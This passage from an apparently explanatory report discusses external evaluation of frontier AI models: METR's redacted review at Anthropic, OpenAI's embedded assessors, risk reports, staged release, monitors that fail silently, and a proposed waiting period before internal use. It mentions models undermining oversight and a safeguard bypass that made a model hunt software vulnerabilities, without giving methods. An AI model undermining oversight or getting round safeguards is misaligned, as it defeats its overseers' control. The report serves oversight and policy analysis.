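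This access let METR check a public claim against private evidence. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic called it plausible that the factor was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, a calculation that outsiders could not have done from the public version.

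METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where redactions affected them. Anthropic said in its October announcement on independent evaluators that it can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. These redactions covered so much that readers have to take METR's judgment largely on trust.

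OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four embedded assessors on 16 November. Before the assessors publish, OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms for two of them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's plans for METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal activity of models.

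| Evaluator | Time and staff | Subject | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | 11 weeks, about 2.5 people | Whether AI speeds up research | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months, six people | Whether models undermine oversight | Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
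| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | No published results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Not given | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers only that run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not given | Internal activity of models in training | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These arrangements fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, complains that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for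 such work, that assessors can ask to talk to others, and that it expects to deepen the access over time. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

Embedding is too slow to use for deciding whether to launch a particular model, since Apollo's four months span two and a half of OpenAI's 49-day gaps between releases. It is better suited to questions that stay the same from one model to the next, such as whether training rewards deception or whether the monitors work.

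### Risk reports for all models at once

Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports cover all its models at once, which saves work when releases are frequent. The August 2026 report covered the models of 15 July, and METR reviewed two of its sections.

METR's best guess in its October review, which covered misalignment, was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the same methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

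A safety conclusion that depends on a model's limited ability may not hold for the next strong model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by the end of November, Anthropic had said it met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

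METR published the two reviews 97 and 113 days after 15 July. By then, Anthropic had completed five more launches, from Opus 5 to Haiku 5.5. A periodic report therefore depends on its rule for updates, and Anthropic's rule would be easier to check if it included a specific number of points.

### Staged release and monitoring

In a staged release, a few chosen customers get the model first, as with Mythos Preview in April 2026. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.6 in June at the request of the US government, which was reportedly worried about hacking, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. But OpenAI called the preview a "short-term step" and said that such government access shouldn't become the long-term default.

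A first stage of a few weeks with large customers might have revealed a weakness in Fable 5 before everyone had access. The government's June restriction came three days after the public launch, reportedly because Amazon had found a way around the safeguards to make the model search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the method narrow, so the finding doesn't contradict the paid testers who had found no universal jailbreak.

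The drawback is that the company can keep using the model internally. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from July 2026, warns against delaying public release unless the company also delays development and internal use. If only the public release is delayed, the company's internal lead grows while outside researchers have nothing to examine. A small group of trusted partners also won't use the model as criminals would, so their experience reveals little about deliberate misuse.

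Monitoring after release can catch behavior that tests miss, especially behavior too rare to appear in a few thousand trials. The Anthropic researchers treat it as a second line of defense for both internal and public use. Staff have to spend time reading flagged sessions, and they often find harm only after it has happened. Monitors can also fail silently, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face break-in, so someone has to test them too. METR has already stress-tested OpenAI's monitors, and the two organizations have preliminarily agreed on another test. This defense barely exists for open-weight models, because the developer can't see how people run them or withdraw them.

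### A fixed wait before internal use

Anna Wang, writing as annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a legal minimum wait before a company's staff may use a new model. It would begin at 10 calendar days and could rise to 90 as models develop problems that take longer to find. The steps are as follows:

1. The developer saves a checkpoint and files its hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint of the exact weights. Changing the weights changes the hash, so the auditor can later check which version the staff are using.
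2. Until the wait ends, the developer may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. It may continue to train it.
3. The rule covers a model family once any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait. Models below a fixed level of ability are exempt, and a developer that wrongly claims an exemption pays a penalty.
4. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident. A standards or legislative body then confirms or revokes the decision.

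Training continues during the wait because pausing it would leave developers with fewer saved checkpoints to test. They would also accumulate better methods during the pause and then make a larger jump when training resumed.

Anthropic adopted a narrower version on 30 November. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research meant to improve future models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), also wants Congress to pass a law with speed limits of this kind. He recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as Anthropic's, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) points out.

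Suppose a company finishes training a model every 49 days, OpenAI's median release gap in early 2026, and staff have to wait before using each one. Without a wait, the best model available to staff is between 0 and 49 days old, or 24.5 days on average. A wait adds its full length to that average. The last column converts the wait into ECI points at 14 points a year.

| Wait | Share of the time when staff can't use the newest model | Average number of models waiting | Average age of the best model staff can use | Extra lag in points |
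| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0 | 24.5 days | 0 |
| 10 days | 20% | 0.2 | 34.5 days | 0.4 |
| 14 days | 29% | 0.3 | 38.5 days | 0.5 |
| 60 days | 100% | 1.2 | 84.5 days | 2.3 |
| 90 days | 100% | 1.8 | 114.5 days | 3.5 |

A 10-day wait hardly slows the company. With a 60-day wait, the next model finishes training before the last one's wait ends, so testers sometimes have two models at once. The company can still release a model every 49 days, unless its research slows because staff have weaker tools.

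The table overstates the burden if small upgrades are exempt. At 14 points a year, a company gains 1.9 points every 49 days. If "substantially more capable" meant 5 points, only every third model would have to wait. Small gains would still add up toward that threshold, because each new model is compared with the last one that completed a wait.

The length of the wait also determines which tests fit. A 10-day wait includes six to eight weekdays, enough for a short round of automated tests, and a 14-day wait includes ten. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues lasted 58 days from the first session to the last, so a 60-day wait would leave two days to analyze the results.

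### What companies and critics object to

The most common objection is lost time. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Constantin adds that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, and that more than 100 people are moving to safety and security work. During the delay, the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The best argument for a law that binds every company is that one that waits alone loses ground to its rivals.

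A waiting period may slow companies down less than they fear. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) add waiting periods to a forecasting model of how AI speeds up AI research. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock present this as a criticism, since Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two, but it is reassuring for a company that only wants time to test. The numbers depend heavily on the forecasting model, and nobody has tried a long wait in practice.

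Confidentiality is harder to resolve. A developer doesn't want rivals to learn its methods, and an evaluator has to keep its test questions from the developer if they are to remain useful, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. For training records, Apollo Research suggests that an independent party review the sensitive material and report only the conclusion. METR's work at Anthropic came close to this, and the public got a verdict but little of the evidence. Giving the full report to a body that can act on it would help. Transluce's unredacted findings, for example, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A hash of the weights avoids the problem altogether because it reveals nothing useful about them.

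Embedded evaluators also depend on the company that gives them access. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, pays for its computing and decides whether to grant any request for more access. In return, Transluce may publish which requests OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions, and it can take disputes to the board committee. Apollo can also explain its limits publicly. These rights let the public see when an arrangement is bad, but only a law or a long-term contract could give the evaluator a right to return.

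An early checkpoint may differ from the released model, and the usual answer is to repeat the automated tests on the final weights. A strict hash rule would go further by restarting the wait after any change to the weights. This would close a loophole but also penalize a developer for a late safety fix. annawang leaves room for a compromise that starts the wait from a checkpoint sufficiently similar to the final one, but "similar" would need a definition. A sensible one would limit the change in each dangerous-capability score and require a new behavior audit regardless.

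### A release plan for two models 30 days apart

In the plan below, a flagship goes on sale on day 0 and a mid-tier model on day 30. Outside testers get 28 days (20 weekdays) with a near-final checkpoint of each model, then 10 days with the final weights. This schedule is more generous than recent practice.

| Day | Flagship | Mid-tier model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before −38 | Weekly question sets and behavior audits; engineers build new tests | The same, once its training begins |
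| −38 | Outside access begins; developer files the checkpoint's hash | |
| −28 | Staff may start to use that checkpoint if the tests found nothing serious | |
| −10 | Developer fixes the final weights and files their hash; automated tests start again | |
| −8 | | Outside access begins; comparison with the flagship starts |
| 0 | Public release; monitoring begins | |
| 6 | | Developer decides whether to carry over the flagship's expert results |
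| 6 to 20 | | Attacks on safeguards; experts test dangerous capabilities if necessary |
| 20 | | Developer fixes the final weights; automated tests start again |
| 30 | | Public release; monitoring begins |

The two long windows don't overlap, so one outside team can cover both. The team is busiest from day −8 to day 0, when it has to repeat tests on the flagship while setting up the mid-tier model. Under annawang's rule, the mid-tier model has to wait before internal use only if it proves substantially more capable than the flagship.

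| Work | Shared or run for each model |
| --- | --- |
| Building and debugging tests | Shared |
| Uplift trial | Shared, from the latest periodic trial |
| Expert red-teaming of dangerous capabilities | On the flagship; on the mid-tier model only if the decision on day 6 requires it |
| Review of monitoring and security | Shared, if both models run on the same systems |
| All other automated tests, the behavior audit and attacks on safeguards | Each model |

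The automated tests run on each model's near-final checkpoint and again on its final weights, making four rounds for the two models. With 40 runs at once, a round takes about seven days, so the four rounds take 28 of the plan's 68 days. A round in the final ten days therefore leaves about three days for set-up and review. Expert time is scarcer, so the plan keeps two weeks free after day 6 in case the mid-tier model scores higher than expected.

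If the company brings the mid-tier launch forward to day 21, outside access has to begin on day −17, and the team has to run full tests on both models at once for a week. A fault in the flagship's final weights is more disruptive, because fixing it changes the weights and the flagship then needs another ten days of tests. The team also has to restart the mid-tier model's comparison from the corrected flagship, and both launch dates move.
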